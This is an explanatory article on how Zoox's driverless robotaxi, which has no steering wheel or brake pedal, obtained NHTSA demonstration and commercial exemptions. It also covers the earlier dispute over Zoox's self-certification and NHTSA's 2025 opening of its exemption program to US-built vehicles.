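# Zoox's Federal Exemptions: From the 2025 Demonstration Permission to Paid Rides in 2026

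## Why a car without a steering wheel needs federal permission

Zoox, an American subsidiary of Amazon, builds and runs robotaxis, which are cars that carry passengers with no human driver. Its vehicle has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but US vehicle safety rules still require some equipment that only a human driver would use. To put such a vehicle on the road, a company needs an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the US Department of Transportation that sets and enforces those rules.

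NHTSA has given Zoox two exemptions. In August 2025 it let the company demonstrate the vehicle on public roads but not charge fares. On 30 July 2026 it announced an exemption for commercial service.

### The vehicle

Zoox's filings call the vehicle a "sedan", but Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, describes a boxy car with four inward-facing seats. It can travel in either direction, so it has no permanent front or back. It is electric, and Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), a letter to NHTSA, gives its maximum loaded weight as 3,000 kilograms.

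An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that replace a human driver, drives the car. Zoox employees can remotely advise the ADS or have a vehicle pull over. The industry calls this remote assistance, as distinct from remote driving, in which a person controls the vehicle from a distance. The car counts as a purpose-built robotaxi because Zoox designed it from the start to work without a driver.

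Zoox does not sell its vehicles. It told NHTSA that it owns the whole fleet and handles the maintenance, routing and customer support itself. It presented this as a safety advantage because the vehicles never leave its control, so it can deal with a problem in all of them at once. The fleet is small, with 105 vehicles in August 2026 according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

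### Standards and self-certification

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) are rules that NHTSA issues under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act). Each standard covers a subject, such as windshield defrosting (No. 103), rear visibility (No. 111), or the brakes of cars and other light vehicles (No. 135). Some provisions require the vehicle to achieve a result, such as stopping within a given distance. Others require a particular piece of equipment or specify how a person must be able to operate it.

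The United States relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve new models before they go on sale. Under section 30115 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle complies with every applicable standard and shows this on a label permanently fixed to the vehicle. A company may not issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. The manufacturer therefore interprets the standards first, and NHTSA may disagree later, as it did with Zoox.

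Under Section 30112, nobody may "manufacture for sale, sell, offer for sale" or import a vehicle, or introduce it into interstate commerce, unless the vehicle both complies with the standards and carries a certification. The U.S. Code lists exceptions, including vehicles for export and vehicles at least 25 years old, but it has no general exception for a vehicle that departs from a standard and is just as safe as one that complies. A manufacturer that wants to argue its vehicle is just as safe has to do so in an application for an exemption.

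The ban applies even to a company that never sells its cars, because it also covers putting them into interstate commerce. In December 2015, Congress added an exception for manufacturers that do so solely to test or evaluate a vehicle and agree not to sell it afterwards. This exception would have been unnecessary if the ban did not cover road testing. It would not have helped Zoox, because it covers only manufacturers that had already distributed certified vehicles in the United States before it became law. The established carmakers meet that condition, but Zoox, founded in 2014, had no vehicle on the market by then.

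### The brake pedal

A car with working brakes can still violate FMVSS No. 135, the federal brake standard. NHTSA published the standard in 1995 on the assumption that each vehicle would have a human driver, according to a law firm's briefing, Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The standard requires that the service brakes, which slow the car in ordinary driving, "shall be activated by means of a foot control," as quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026). The parking brake must have a hand or foot control. The brake warning light must be in clear view of the driver, according to another law firm's article, Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

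In Zoox's vehicle, the automated driving system (ADS) commands the brakes electronically. The car could stop in half the distance the standard allows and still fail, because it has no brake pedal. NHTSA used this example in *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements*, the Federal Register notice requesting public comment on Zoox's commercial application.

Zoox could in principle satisfy the rule's wording by fitting a pedal that nobody is supposed to use, but that might make the car less safe. Both law firms point out that a passenger could press the pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the automated driving system (ADS).

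NHTSA confirmed to a trade journalist that no FMVSS requires an accelerator pedal (Cannon, 2026, *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*). NHTSA's grant of the commercial exemption (2026) lists eight standards that the vehicle does not fully meet, which cover such things as wipers, mirrors, lamps, glass and brakes. None of them is a standard for steering, although headlines usually mention the missing steering wheel first.

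A company that adapts ordinary cars does not need an exemption. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet and leads the US industry, uses ordinary passenger cars fitted with an ADS. These cars keep their original pedals, mirrors and wipers, and they still meet the standards when nobody is in the driver's seat. The same is true of most robotaxis now on US roads, according to the law firm Sidley's later briefing, *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles*.

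A robotaxi with an unused brake pedal can go into service without NHTSA's permission, but the same software in a car without the pedal needs an exemption, because the FMVSS cover the vehicle and its equipment. No standard yet governs how well an ADS drives, as NHTSA acknowledged when it granted the commercial exemption, in a passage that Axios quotes. Needing an exemption is therefore a poor guide to whether a robotaxi drives more or less safely than its competitors. NHTSA can still address bad driving by an ADS by investigating safety defects and overseeing recalls, whether or not the vehicle meets every standard.

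NHTSA is also rewriting the standards. On 26 June 2026 it published a proposal to require hand and foot brake controls only in vehicles with manual driving controls. Every vehicle would still have to stop within the same distances. For a car without a pedal, the measurement would start when the ADS sends the electronic braking command, rather than when a foot applies force, as it does today. The proposal would also require onboard systems to work the brakes, so a car could not depend on outside signals for braking.

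NHTSA suggested in its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it finishes this and similar changes. Tesla appears to be counting on such changes, since it has not requested an exemption for its Cybercab, a two-seat car also meant to run without a driver. But a proposal has no effect until NHTSA issues a final rule, and the brake proposal was still pending when the agency announced Zoox's commercial exemption.

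### Two kinds of exemption

The Safety Act offers two relevant exemptions. A demonstration exemption lets a company use noncompliant vehicles for limited purposes such as research or showing them to the public. For vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), NHTSA handles requests for this exemption through its Automated Vehicle Exemption Program (AVEP), which did not cover US-built vehicles until 2025. A commercial exemption lets a manufacturer sell or commercially deploy a limited number of noncompliant vehicles for a limited time. Lawyers usually call it a Part 555 exemption, after the regulation that governs it.

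| | Demonstration exemption | Commercial exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Legal section | 49 U.S.C. 30114(a) | 49 U.S.C. 30113 and 49 CFR Part 555 |
| Purpose | Research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show or display | Temporary sale or commercial deployment |
| Vehicles covered | For Zoox, only the individual vehicles that NHTSA listed | Zoox's model, up to the numerical limit |
| Public comment | Not required | Required |
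| Numerical limit | None in the statute | 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period |
| Longest term | None in the statute; NHTSA gave Zoox one year | Two years, renewable on a new application |
| Fares | NHTSA barred them for Zoox | Possible, with state and local approval |

The limits in the right-hand column apply to an applicant like Zoox, which argued that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. The U.S. Code also allows commercial exemptions on other grounds, and sets somewhat different limits for a small manufacturer in financial difficulty.

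Congress created the demonstration exemption in a single sentence that lists the permitted purposes and leaves the terms to the government. NHTSA can grant one by letter, without first publishing the request. For a commercial exemption, it must publish a notice of the application, take comments, find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest, and publish its reasons if it grants the exemption. With fewer steps required, the demonstration exemption came faster. Zoox requested it on 5 June 2025 and received it on 4 August. The company applied for the commercial exemption later that August and waited more than eleven months.

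The ban on fares came from NHTSA, not Congress. Section 30114(a) does not mention money. Zoox pointed this out in a footnote to its June 2025 request, adding that NHTSA had recognized earlier that year that some commercial operation might be compatible with this kind of exemption. Zoox nevertheless offered to run the demonstration without revenue from fares through its app, and NHTSA made the absence of revenue-generating fares a condition in its letter of 4 August 2025. A demonstration exemption that allows fares is therefore conceivable under the statute, but Zoox did not have one. To charge passengers, it needed either different terms from NHTSA or a commercial exemption.

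### What the states decide

Even a commercial exemption does not by itself allow Zoox to charge for rides, because the federal government regulates the vehicle while the states regulate its use on their roads. For an ordinary car, NHTSA writes the brake standard, the state registers the car and licenses the driver, and state or local authorities license taxis. A state may not set a different standard for any aspect of vehicle performance that an FMVSS already covers, but it may decide whether and how driverless cars operate within its borders. Sidley notes that some states still restrict them heavily. Because a driverless car has no driver to license, the state gives permission to the company and its service instead.

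NHTSA's demonstration exemption letter requires the vehicles and their operation to comply with all state and local laws, and each vehicle to have whatever permits apply on the roads it uses. A company with a federal exemption must therefore still meet state requirements, and a state permit does not lift the federal ban in section 30112.

The division between federal and state oversight is less clear in practice, because NHTSA can attach detailed operating terms to an exemption. The August 2025 letter specified where Zoox could drive, its top speeds there and the weather in which it had to stop. NHTSA does not ordinarily set such limits for a robotaxi that meets the FMVSS. Because Zoox left out the pedal, it became subject to federal oversight on matters that Waymo settles mainly with the states.

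When NHTSA announced the commercial exemption, Funk reported that Zoox could begin charging fares once it also had state and local approval. By then the company was carrying passengers for free in Las Vegas and San Francisco, and according to Smart Cities Dive, it was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides.

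## Zoox's claim that its vehicle already complied, and the federal investigation

For three years before requesting its first exemption, Zoox maintained that it did not need one. On 30 June 2022 it put a label on its vehicle certifying that it met every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS), and in July it announced the certification. NHTSA began asking questions that September. It closed the resulting investigation on 4 August 2025, the day it granted the demonstration exemption.

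### The 2022 certification

Jesse Levinson, Zoox's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Reuters that Zoox had spent extra time and money on a vehicle that needed no exemption so that it could "control our own destiny" and deploy at scale (Lee, 2022). At the time, a US-built robotaxi could get only the commercial exemption, which was capped at 2,500 vehicles a year. Levinson said that Zoox's factory site in Fremont, California, could produce tens of thousands. He acknowledged that self-certification set a higher bar and made Zoox liable for the vehicle's safety.

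Other companies sought exemptions. Cruise, a robotaxi developer that General Motors then controlled, applied to NHTSA in 2022 for an exemption for the Origin, a similar vehicle with facing seats. A source close to Cruise told Lee that the company considered applying more responsible. Nuro had an exemption for the R2, a small delivery vehicle with no room for people, though it expected its next model to comply with the standards.

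Cruise's caution did not quickly win it an exemption. As late as March 2025, NHTSA had not granted a commercial exemption to any autonomous passenger vehicle, according to *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025), a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Zoox avoided that wait by certifying its own vehicle, but it risked NHTSA rejecting its reading of the rules after the cars were on the road.

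### NHTSA's questions

On 6 September 2022, NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* required the company to answer 20 questions about the basis for its certification. A company officer had to sign the answers under oath by 7 November. An incomplete or untruthful response could cost Zoox up to $24,423 a day, to a maximum of about $122 million, whether or not the car complied.

In two of the questions, NHTSA pointed to positions it had already published. In December 2020, it had written that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle without a brake pedal to the foot-control provision of FMVSS No. 135. Zoox objected in a public comment dated 20 January 2021. In March 2022, NHTSA amended its occupant protection standards to accommodate vehicles with an ADS, but added in a footnote that a company wanting to make a vehicle driven solely by an ADS for sale would probably still need an exemption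 until the agency changed other standards too.

Zoox therefore knew the agency's view of the brake pedal when it certified the car. But it had told NHTSA in the spring of 2022 that it was going to certify the car, and had invited agency staff to Foster City, California, to see the vehicle and discuss the process.

Some of NHTSA's other questions concerned the word "driver". Federal regulations define a driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system". NHTSA asked whether the Zoox vehicle had a driver and, if so, who or what it was. If the ADS was the driver, Zoox had to explain how software could use hand-operated controls and see warning lights. If there was no driver, Zoox could argue that provisions about a driver's reach and view did not apply, but that argument would not cover provisions that never mention a driver.

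The wiper standard, FMVSS No. 104, is one of these. It reads, "Each vehicle shall have a power-driven windshield wiping system." NHTSA cited this requirement alongside a social media post in which Zoox explained that cars have wipers to keep the view clear in rain and added, "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue." In its response to the agency, Zoox said it had classified the vehicle as a passenger car.

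The agency also asked which end of the car was the front, since the car travels in both directions and many provisions distinguish front from rear. It asked whether the turn signals shut off automatically when the steering wheel turned back, as FMVSS No. 108 provides, and whether the car had inside and outside mirrors.

### Zoox's legal argument

Zoox (2022) replied on the day of the deadline. Many of the answers are blacked out in the public copy, including the one on turn signals, but the general argument is legible.

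Zoox began with the Safety Act, which defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for the *performance* of a vehicle or its equipment. Zoox took this to mean that Congress had told NHTSA to set results and leave the design to manufacturers. For any provision "that could be read to require" particular hardware or a manual control, Zoox considered the provision's origin and safety purpose, and asked how that purpose applied to a car that drives itself.

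It then cited cases in which NHTSA had interpreted old rules flexibly to allow new technology. In 1999 the agency considered a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted automatically. The design violated the literal text of FMVSS No. 102, which dealt with starting a car while it is in gear. NHTSA read the rule as covering only a start by the driver, because that reading served the rule's purpose. In January 2016 the agency accepted that a vehicle could satisfy the phrase "service brake to be depressed" in FMVSS No. 114 by applying the brake itself.

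The last part of the argument concerned testing. A manufacturer does not have to use NHTSA's test procedures and may rely on other tests, simulation or engineering analysis. NHTSA had confirmed in its December 2020 notice that a manufacturer using reasonable care may certify a vehicle that the agency's procedures do not fit. Zoox reported that it could assess 20 standards with NHTSA's published procedures as written and four more with minor adjustments. For another three, it devised its own way of applying the controls but otherwise followed the procedure. It hired many of the test houses that NHTSA uses.

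Zoox's argument about testing is sound, but it does not address the main dispute. A test procedure checks whether a car meets a requirement, and the foot control is itself a requirement. NHTSA had ruled out certifying a car without a pedal in the same notice that Zoox relied on to argue that it could choose its test methods.

The precedents help Zoox more, though they differ from its case in two ways. First, the phrase "service brake to be depressed" doesn't specify what must depress the brake, while FMVSS No. 135 specifies a foot control. Second, NHTSA itself adopted the generous reading in both precedents, and in 1999 it also announced that it would start updating the rule's text. Zoox adopted its reading alone, and that reading contradicted one the agency had already published.

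### The audit query and the inspection

InsideEVs' *Feds Reviewing Self-Certified Zoox Robotaxi After Public Road Debut* reported that by February 2023 Zoox was driving the vehicle on public roads in California under a state permit that depended on the vehicle's certification. On 3 March NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) opened Audit Query AQ23001 to examine the process and technical data behind the certification. The audit's opening summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), raised concerns about the extent to which Zoox had relied on test procedures it had created itself, and about its conclusion that some standards did not apply because of the vehicle's unusual configuration.

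When NHTSA opened the investigation, it listed one vehicle, from model year 2023. By the end, the investigation covered all 64 purpose-built vehicles that Zoox had certified, according to the agency's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025). The increase suggests that Zoox kept certifying vehicles during the investigation.

In 2024 three NHTSA employees inspected two vehicles at a Zoox facility in Las Vegas. They brought calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape, the Inquirer reported. The agency sent Zoox its inspection report that December but did not publish it. The Washington Post obtained copies through public records requests to the California and Nevada motor vehicle departments. Its March 2025 story is the main public account of what the inspectors found.

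The inspectors recorded "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. The story mentions missing brake pedals, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers and defoggers, and a windshield with the wrong type of glass. These match five of the eight standards from which NHTSA exempted the car in July 2026. The other three cover lamps, protection in interior impacts and crash protection for occupants. The inspectors may have cited the same three, but the story does not name them. The missing steering wheel was not among the violations, because NHTSA had changed its standards in 2022.

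The windshield glass differs from the other items because the wrong glass could endanger people in a crash. Michael Brooks, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, called it "a big screwup". He thought it raised the question of what other problems only crash tests would reveal. A car that no human drives arguably has no use for a mirror or a brake pedal, and experts told the Post that many of the findings did not necessarily cast doubt on the vehicle's safety. Zoox told the newspaper that its recent discussions with NHTSA were about mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a brake pedal, and that its ADS did not rely on such equipment, but the company did not mention the glass.

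Zoox also sent NHTSA a formal response to the inspection report. The response does not appear to be public, but Zoox cited it in June 2025 to support its view that the certification was reasonable.

An "apparent" noncompliance is a finding by inspectors, not a final decision by the agency. It could have resulted in one, since under NHTSA's procedures such findings can lead to a recall. Outside experts disagreed mainly about what the findings showed about Zoox. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law who studies autonomous vehicles, noted that they did not mean the vehicle was inherently unsafe and did not show how well its ADS handled traffic. Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, took them as proof that Zoox was "willing to bend the rules to make progress". In his view, the company had put its cars on the road first and counted on growing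 faster than regulators could respond.

Koopman's criticism fits the sequence of events, but Zoox had announced its intentions and NHTSA acted slowly. More than two years passed between the certification and the inspection report, and the agency let the cars keep running during that time.

### Interpretation or exemption

Zoox gave way in practice on 5 June 2025, when it requested a demonstration exemption after what both sides described as discussions, but it did not withdraw its legal argument. In the request, it maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith "under a reasonable and logical reading of the FMVSS". It recognized that NHTSA read the standards as requiring hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors even in a vehicle that only an ADS can drive.

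NHTSA had previously recognized that a driver's seat and at least some manual driving controls were unnecessary. Zoox wrote in a footnote that this could be seen as making the remaining requirements ambiguous, and that NHTSA could resolve the ambiguity by issuing an interpretation, as it had for the hybrid car in 1999. An industry group that represents Zoox had asked the agency for something similar in January 2025. But Zoox understood NHTSA's position to be that only an exemption would suffice.

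An interpretation explains what a rule already means, so a favorable one would have supported Zoox's 2022 certification and let it build as many cars as it liked. Other manufacturers could also have relied on it. An exemption assumes that the vehicle does not comply, and it let NHTSA decide which cars could run and on what conditions.

NHTSA had the stronger argument on the pedal and the wipers, because the text of the standards names that equipment. The change to the steering wheel rules also supports NHTSA, although it looks like Zoox's best example. The agency made that change by amending the standards, and it warned in the same rulemaking that other standards would probably need amendment too. Its June 2026 brake proposal took the same approach. Zoox's point is stronger as a complaint about policy, because NHTSA had accepted that a car may have no steering wheel but still insisted on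 mirrors and a pedal for a driver who could not steer.

### The settlement of August 2025

Zoox made its request on the stated understanding that it would keep operating its existing robotaxis on public roads while NHTSA considered the request, and that the exemption would fully resolve the concerns behind the audit query. A pending request does not lift the ban in section 30112, so for two months Zoox had no exemption while it drove cars that NHTSA believed to be noncompliant. The agency recorded no order to stop.

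On 4 August NHTSA granted the exemption and closed the investigation. Among other conditions, NHTSA (2025) required Zoox to cover or remove any statement that the vehicles complied with all applicable FMVSS, and to display instead a notice inside and outside each car that it was subject to an exemption. Zoox therefore had to cover or remove the label it had announced in July 2022, but it did not have to say that the label had been wrong.

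The exemption did not cover certain model year 2023 vehicles. Zoox had requested it only for model years 2024 and 2026, and it took those 2023 vehicles off public roads. NHTSA did not say how many there were, and it withheld the list of exempted vehicles as confidential business information. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Exempts Amazon's Steering-Wheel-Free Zoox Robotaxi* noted that it was unclear how many cars were running when the agency announced the exemption on 6 August. NHTSA said it closed the case because every purpose-built Zoox vehicle then operating on US public roads had an exemption. The American Bazaar quoted a statement in which Zoox said it was excited to "put these discussions behind us".

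The closure settled the status of the cars from that day on, but not whether the 2022 certification had been lawful. NHTSA called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles when it could have sought an exemption, but it did not find that the company had failed to use reasonable care or had issued a false or misleading certificate. It also made no formal decision at that point on the inspectors' "apparent" noncompliances. It first stated outright that the car did not comply with parts of eight standards a year later, when it granted the commercial exemption. No court has ruled on Zoox's reading of the law.

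NHTSA mentioned no fine, recall or admission of fault in its closing summary or public announcement. Zoox seems to have paid no penalty for driving on public roads for more than two years under a certification that the agency disputed. But the exemption did not expressly excuse that driving, and NHTSA said it would take "additional action if warranted".

The closure also left other manufacturers free to certify such vehicles themselves, at the same risk, and Tesla may do so with the Cybercab. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, told Axios in August 2026 that NHTSA had made this easier by acknowledging the lack of a standard for ADS driving. That may spare Tesla questions about its camera-based system, but NHTSA's objection to Zoox's certification was about equipment. Until the agency changes the brake standard, a company that certifies a car without a brake pedal will face the same objection.

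## How the demonstration program was opened to US-built vehicles

NHTSA had granted demonstration exemptions to driverless vehicles for years, but only to imported ones, so Zoox's US-built robotaxis were not eligible. On 24 April 2025, the agency opened the program to US-built vehicles with a two-page letter, without changing any regulation. Zoox applied six weeks later, and it ended its dispute with NHTSA by accepting a demonstration exemption.

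### An exemption that grew out of import law

The demonstration exemption was limited to vehicles built abroad because of the history of section 30114(a), not its text. NHTSA set out that history in a proposed rule, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). Congress wrote the provision to refine an existing practice, in which NHTSA and the US Customs Service let some noncompliant vehicles into the country. Congress moved the provision from title 15 of the U.S. Code to its present place in 1994, when it reorganized the Safety Act without intending to change the substance.

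NHTSA implemented the provision through its import rules, 49 CFR Part 591. Many in the industry call the program for research and demonstration vehicles "Box 7", after the box importers tick on the declaration form.

In a 1992 notice, the agency said that a single exemption could cover a fleet of test vehicles. In a 1993 notice, it described a demonstration as exhibiting a vehicle's operation or use, both in the showroom and on the road. That description fits a free robotaxi service reasonably well. The agency also worried that an importer might claim to want a car for static display and then drive it for pleasure.

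NHTSA usually bans fares because of a similar worry. A company could use a demonstration as a pretext for running a business, and NHTSA considers it hard to separate the two motives once an operation earns money. With a flat ban, the agency does not have to judge which motive applies.

NHTSA granted the first exemption for a vehicle with an ADS in 2016. As requests increased, it set up the Automated Vehicle Exemption Program (AVEP) within the Box 7 program in 2018. In its April 2025 letter, NHTSA (2025) reported that from 2016 through 2024 it had exempted 347 imported ADS vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states. The table also includes an earlier count from the proposed rule and a later one from NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a Federal Register notice.

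| Period | Imported ADS vehicles exempted | Projects | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 through 2023 | 293 | 249 | 25 |
| 2016 through 2024 | 347 | 295 | 31 |
| 2016 through 2025 | More than 460 | More than 360 | 31 |

Through 2024, these projects averaged about 1.2 vehicles each, and many exemptions covered a single vehicle. The vehicles often ran on a fixed route that NHTSA had reviewed turn by turn, and a company might need an amendment to add one stop.

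Under the import-only program, a company could ask NHTSA for permission to demonstrate a shuttle without a steering wheel on American streets only if the shuttle was built abroad. Established carmakers could rely on their 2015 testing exception instead. Foley & Lardner's *Driving Into 2026*, a law firm's review, points out that the restriction therefore mattered most to newer companies that manufactured in the United States.

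Those companies could apply for a commercial exemption, but by January 2025 NHTSA had received fewer than five such applications for ADS vehicles and had granted one.

### Two attempts to open the program by rule

NHTSA had tried to close the gap before. Around the start of 2021, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, it issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes public comment. *Research and Development Opportunities Expand for US Vehicle and Equipment Manufacturers* (2021), an alert from the law firm Butzel, describes the rule's terms. Companies that already made compliant vehicles in the United States could operate noncompliant ones for research or demonstration after sending NHTSA specified information. Newer companies needed the agency's approval first. Exempted use could last three years, and companies could not transfer title to the vehicles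 or use them commercially beyond the research or demonstration.

The rule evidently did not last. Four years later, NHTSA wrote that it had applied section 30114(a) only to imported vehicles and was still working on a rule to create an equivalent for domestic ones.

It made that statement in the proposal for the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP), the same document that sets out the provision's history. The Biden administration first released the proposal on 20 December 2024 (James, 2025, *NHTSA proposes rules for US vehicles with automated driving systems*). It appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office.

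AV STEP would have been a voluntary national program for driverless vehicles, whether they met the FMVSS or needed an exemption. An applicant would have prepared a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system was acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. An independent assessor would have examined it before NHTSA decided on the application. The agency would then have set terms, collected regular reports and published much of what it received.

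The proposal treated US-built and imported vehicles the same for exemptions. NHTSA based this reading of section 30114(a) on its text, which contains no restriction on country of origin. The agency also pointed to the next subsection, which covers replica vehicles. That subsection is worded just as broadly, and NHTSA already applied it to vehicles built in the United States and abroad.

NHTSA began with imports because the provision originated in import law, but Congress did not write that limit into the text. The Trump administration later agreed with its predecessor that US-built vehicles were eligible.

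They differed on what a company should have to do to get the exemption. NHTSA had designed AV STEP partly because it considered AVEP a poor fit for large operations. In the proposal, it called AVEP effective for overseeing small numbers of vehicles but found its detailed, back-and-forth review less efficient for larger fleets.

AV STEP would also have relaxed the ban on fares by letting an applicant charge customers if it disclosed its commercial plans and showed that the exemption served a public interest. Zoox was probably referring to this passage in June 2025, when it reminded NHTSA that the agency had recently accepted some commercial operation as compatible with a demonstration exemption.

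### The letter of 24 April 2025

The new administration acted before either rulemaking was finished. On 24 April 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced an "AV Framework" whose three principles were to prioritize the safety of driverless vehicles already on the road, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enable commercial deployment. The first actions under the framework were to streamline crash reporting and open AVEP to US-built vehicles.

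NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, made the second change in an open letter. He wrote that the agency would start considering applications for US-built vehicles, provided they were for "non-commercial purposes that involve research or demonstration". Interested companies were to email the agency's Automation Exemptions Division. NHTSA later explained that the change applied to all types of US-made vehicles and equipment, with or without an automated driving system.

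Simshauser also promised that a Federal Register notice would follow "soon". NHTSA described the expansion in the Federal Register fifteen months later, on 31 July 2026, but cited only the letter as the source of the change.

One of the administration's three arguments for the expansion was equal treatment. Simshauser wrote that vehicles built in the United States must have the same opportunities as foreign ones, and NHTSA later added that the old policy had unintentionally favored companies that manufactured abroad. This is the strongest of the three arguments, because the agency had no safety reason to treat the two groups differently. The announcements were sometimes imprecise about the old policy, though. When NHTSA announced Zoox's exemption, it said that "only foreign AVs" had been eligible before, but eligibility had depended on where a company built a vehicle, not on the company's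 nationality.

The US Department of Transportation's press release for the framework, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework* (2025), also described AVEP as offering simpler and faster procedures. Zoox received an answer in two months, which supports this description. But one case is weak evidence, and NHTSA had already spent more than two years examining the same vehicle in its investigation of Zoox's certification.

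The remaining argument was competition with China. Duffy said in April that the country was "in a race with China to out-innovate", and he mentioned China again when NHTSA exempted Zoox in August. Neither press release includes evidence that the import-only policy had helped Chinese developers or hurt American ones in competing with them. The policy may well have discouraged companies from building prototypes in the United States, as NHTSA argued in 2026, but that would have been a problem even without Chinese competition.

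The program also suited Zoox because it could cover vehicles already built, an advantage the administration did not publicize. Zoox had a fleet on the road that NHTSA considered noncompliant. Under the regulation in force in 2025, a commercial exemption covered only vehicles manufactured on or after the date it took effect, so only a demonstration exemption under section 30114(a) could cover those cars.

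### Acting without a rule

An agency can set policy by writing a general rule, usually after publishing a proposal and considering comments, or by deciding individual cases as they arrive, which lawyers call adjudication. NHTSA had introduced the import program by rule, but it chose adjudication for US-built vehicles.

Simshauser cited section 30114(a) in the April letter but did not argue the legal point. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, observed that no specific regulation covered domestic exemptions and that the letter relied on the statute instead. NHTSA gave a fuller argument in its letter of 4 August 2025 exempting Zoox's vehicles. It acknowledged that it was still developing permanent procedures for US-built vehicles, but wrote that it could meanwhile decide requests through adjudication because the power in section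 30114(a) is "self-executing" and can be used without regulations.

"Self-executing" means that the statute itself gives NHTSA a power it can use directly. The wording of the Safety Act supports this reading. Under section 30114(a), the government "may exempt" a vehicle on terms it decides are necessary. In other parts of the Act, Congress specified more procedure. It allowed exemptions from the ban on disabling safety equipment through regulations that NHTSA prescribes, and it required public notice and comment for each commercial exemption. The Supreme Court has also given agencies wide freedom to choose between rules and case-by-case decisions since *SEC v. Chenery* in 1947.

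Foley & Lardner described the change as a significant expansion of NHTSA's earlier practice but welcomed it as a step toward a level playing field. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Announces First Actions Under Trump Administration’s New Framework* focused mainly on the uncertainty it created. NHTSA was considering the same exemption for US-built vehicles in its pending AV STEP proposal, and the firm could not tell what would happen to that proposal. The law firms that followed the change did not call it unlawful.

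The method can still be criticized even if NHTSA had the power to use it, partly because the public had no say in the April decision. People could comment on AV STEP until 17 March, but AV STEP paired domestic exemptions with safety cases, independent assessors and public reporting. Five weeks later, NHTSA opened the exemption to US-built vehicles without those safeguards.

The biggest loss was in transparency. Under AV STEP, NHTSA would have published basic facts about each application when it arrived, including the location, the number of vehicles and whether the company wanted to carry the public. It would later have published its decision, the zip codes where the vehicles drove and the number of times someone had to recover one. AVEP has no comparable public record for each applicant, and the public version of Zoox's exemption letter has several conditions blacked out.

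A letter is also easier to reverse than a rule. A later chief counsel could stop accepting domestic requests without the rulemaking normally needed to repeal a regulation. A company considering building prototypes in the US therefore has less to rely on than an importer, whose exemption is in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Case-by-case review also takes staff time. Foley & Lardner reported that NHTSA's workforce fell from about 780 to about 575 during 2025, while the agency took on a new group of applicants under a process it had called inefficient for large fleets. NHTSA has tried to reduce the work with an optional application template that lists the information it finds useful.

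The best defense of the letter is that if NHTSA had waited for permanent procedures, Zoox would have received its commercial exemption before the agency proposed them.

### What became of the two rulemakings

The planned rule on domestic exemptions, which has the regulatory number RIN 2127-AM14, would let companies that build vehicles in the United States seek temporary exemptions for uses such as research and demonstrations. NHTSA was working on it before January 2025 and still listed it as current in a July 2025 report to Congress, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *2025 Autonomous Vehicles Federal Policy Wrapped*.

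The Department of Transportation released its new regulatory agenda a year later, on 7 July 2026. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) noted that NHTSA was still developing a proposed rule, although it had already begun to grant the exemptions. On 31 July NHTSA confirmed that it was still drafting the proposal. After publishing it, NHTSA would normally have to take comments and issue a final rule, so US-built vehicles are likely to depend on the letter for some time.

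NHTSA withdrew AV STEP on 26 June 2026, citing its own reevaluation, the public comments and its progress on other initiatives. Crowell reports that the comments conflicted. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit for most potential applicants. The ACES Mobility Coalition, another industry group, saw no meaningful safety benefit in the program. The National Safety Council wanted the program to be mandatory because it did not think companies should run unproven technology on unpredictable public roads.

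Commenters also disagreed about how the program should fit with state and local rules, and some had concerns about the independent assessors, which NHTSA considered essential. The agency concluded that a voluntary program would attract only "sparse participation" and so would not let it oversee many vehicles. It pointed to the expanded AVEP as one of the other ways it was already removing barriers.

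NHTSA had removed one reason to join AV STEP by opening AVEP to US-built vehicles. After April 2025, a company with a noncompliant US-built vehicle could seek an exemption through AVEP without accepting AV STEP's assessments and disclosures. AV STEP would still have offered it the chance to charge fares, but NHTSA was by then also working to speed up the commercial exemption.

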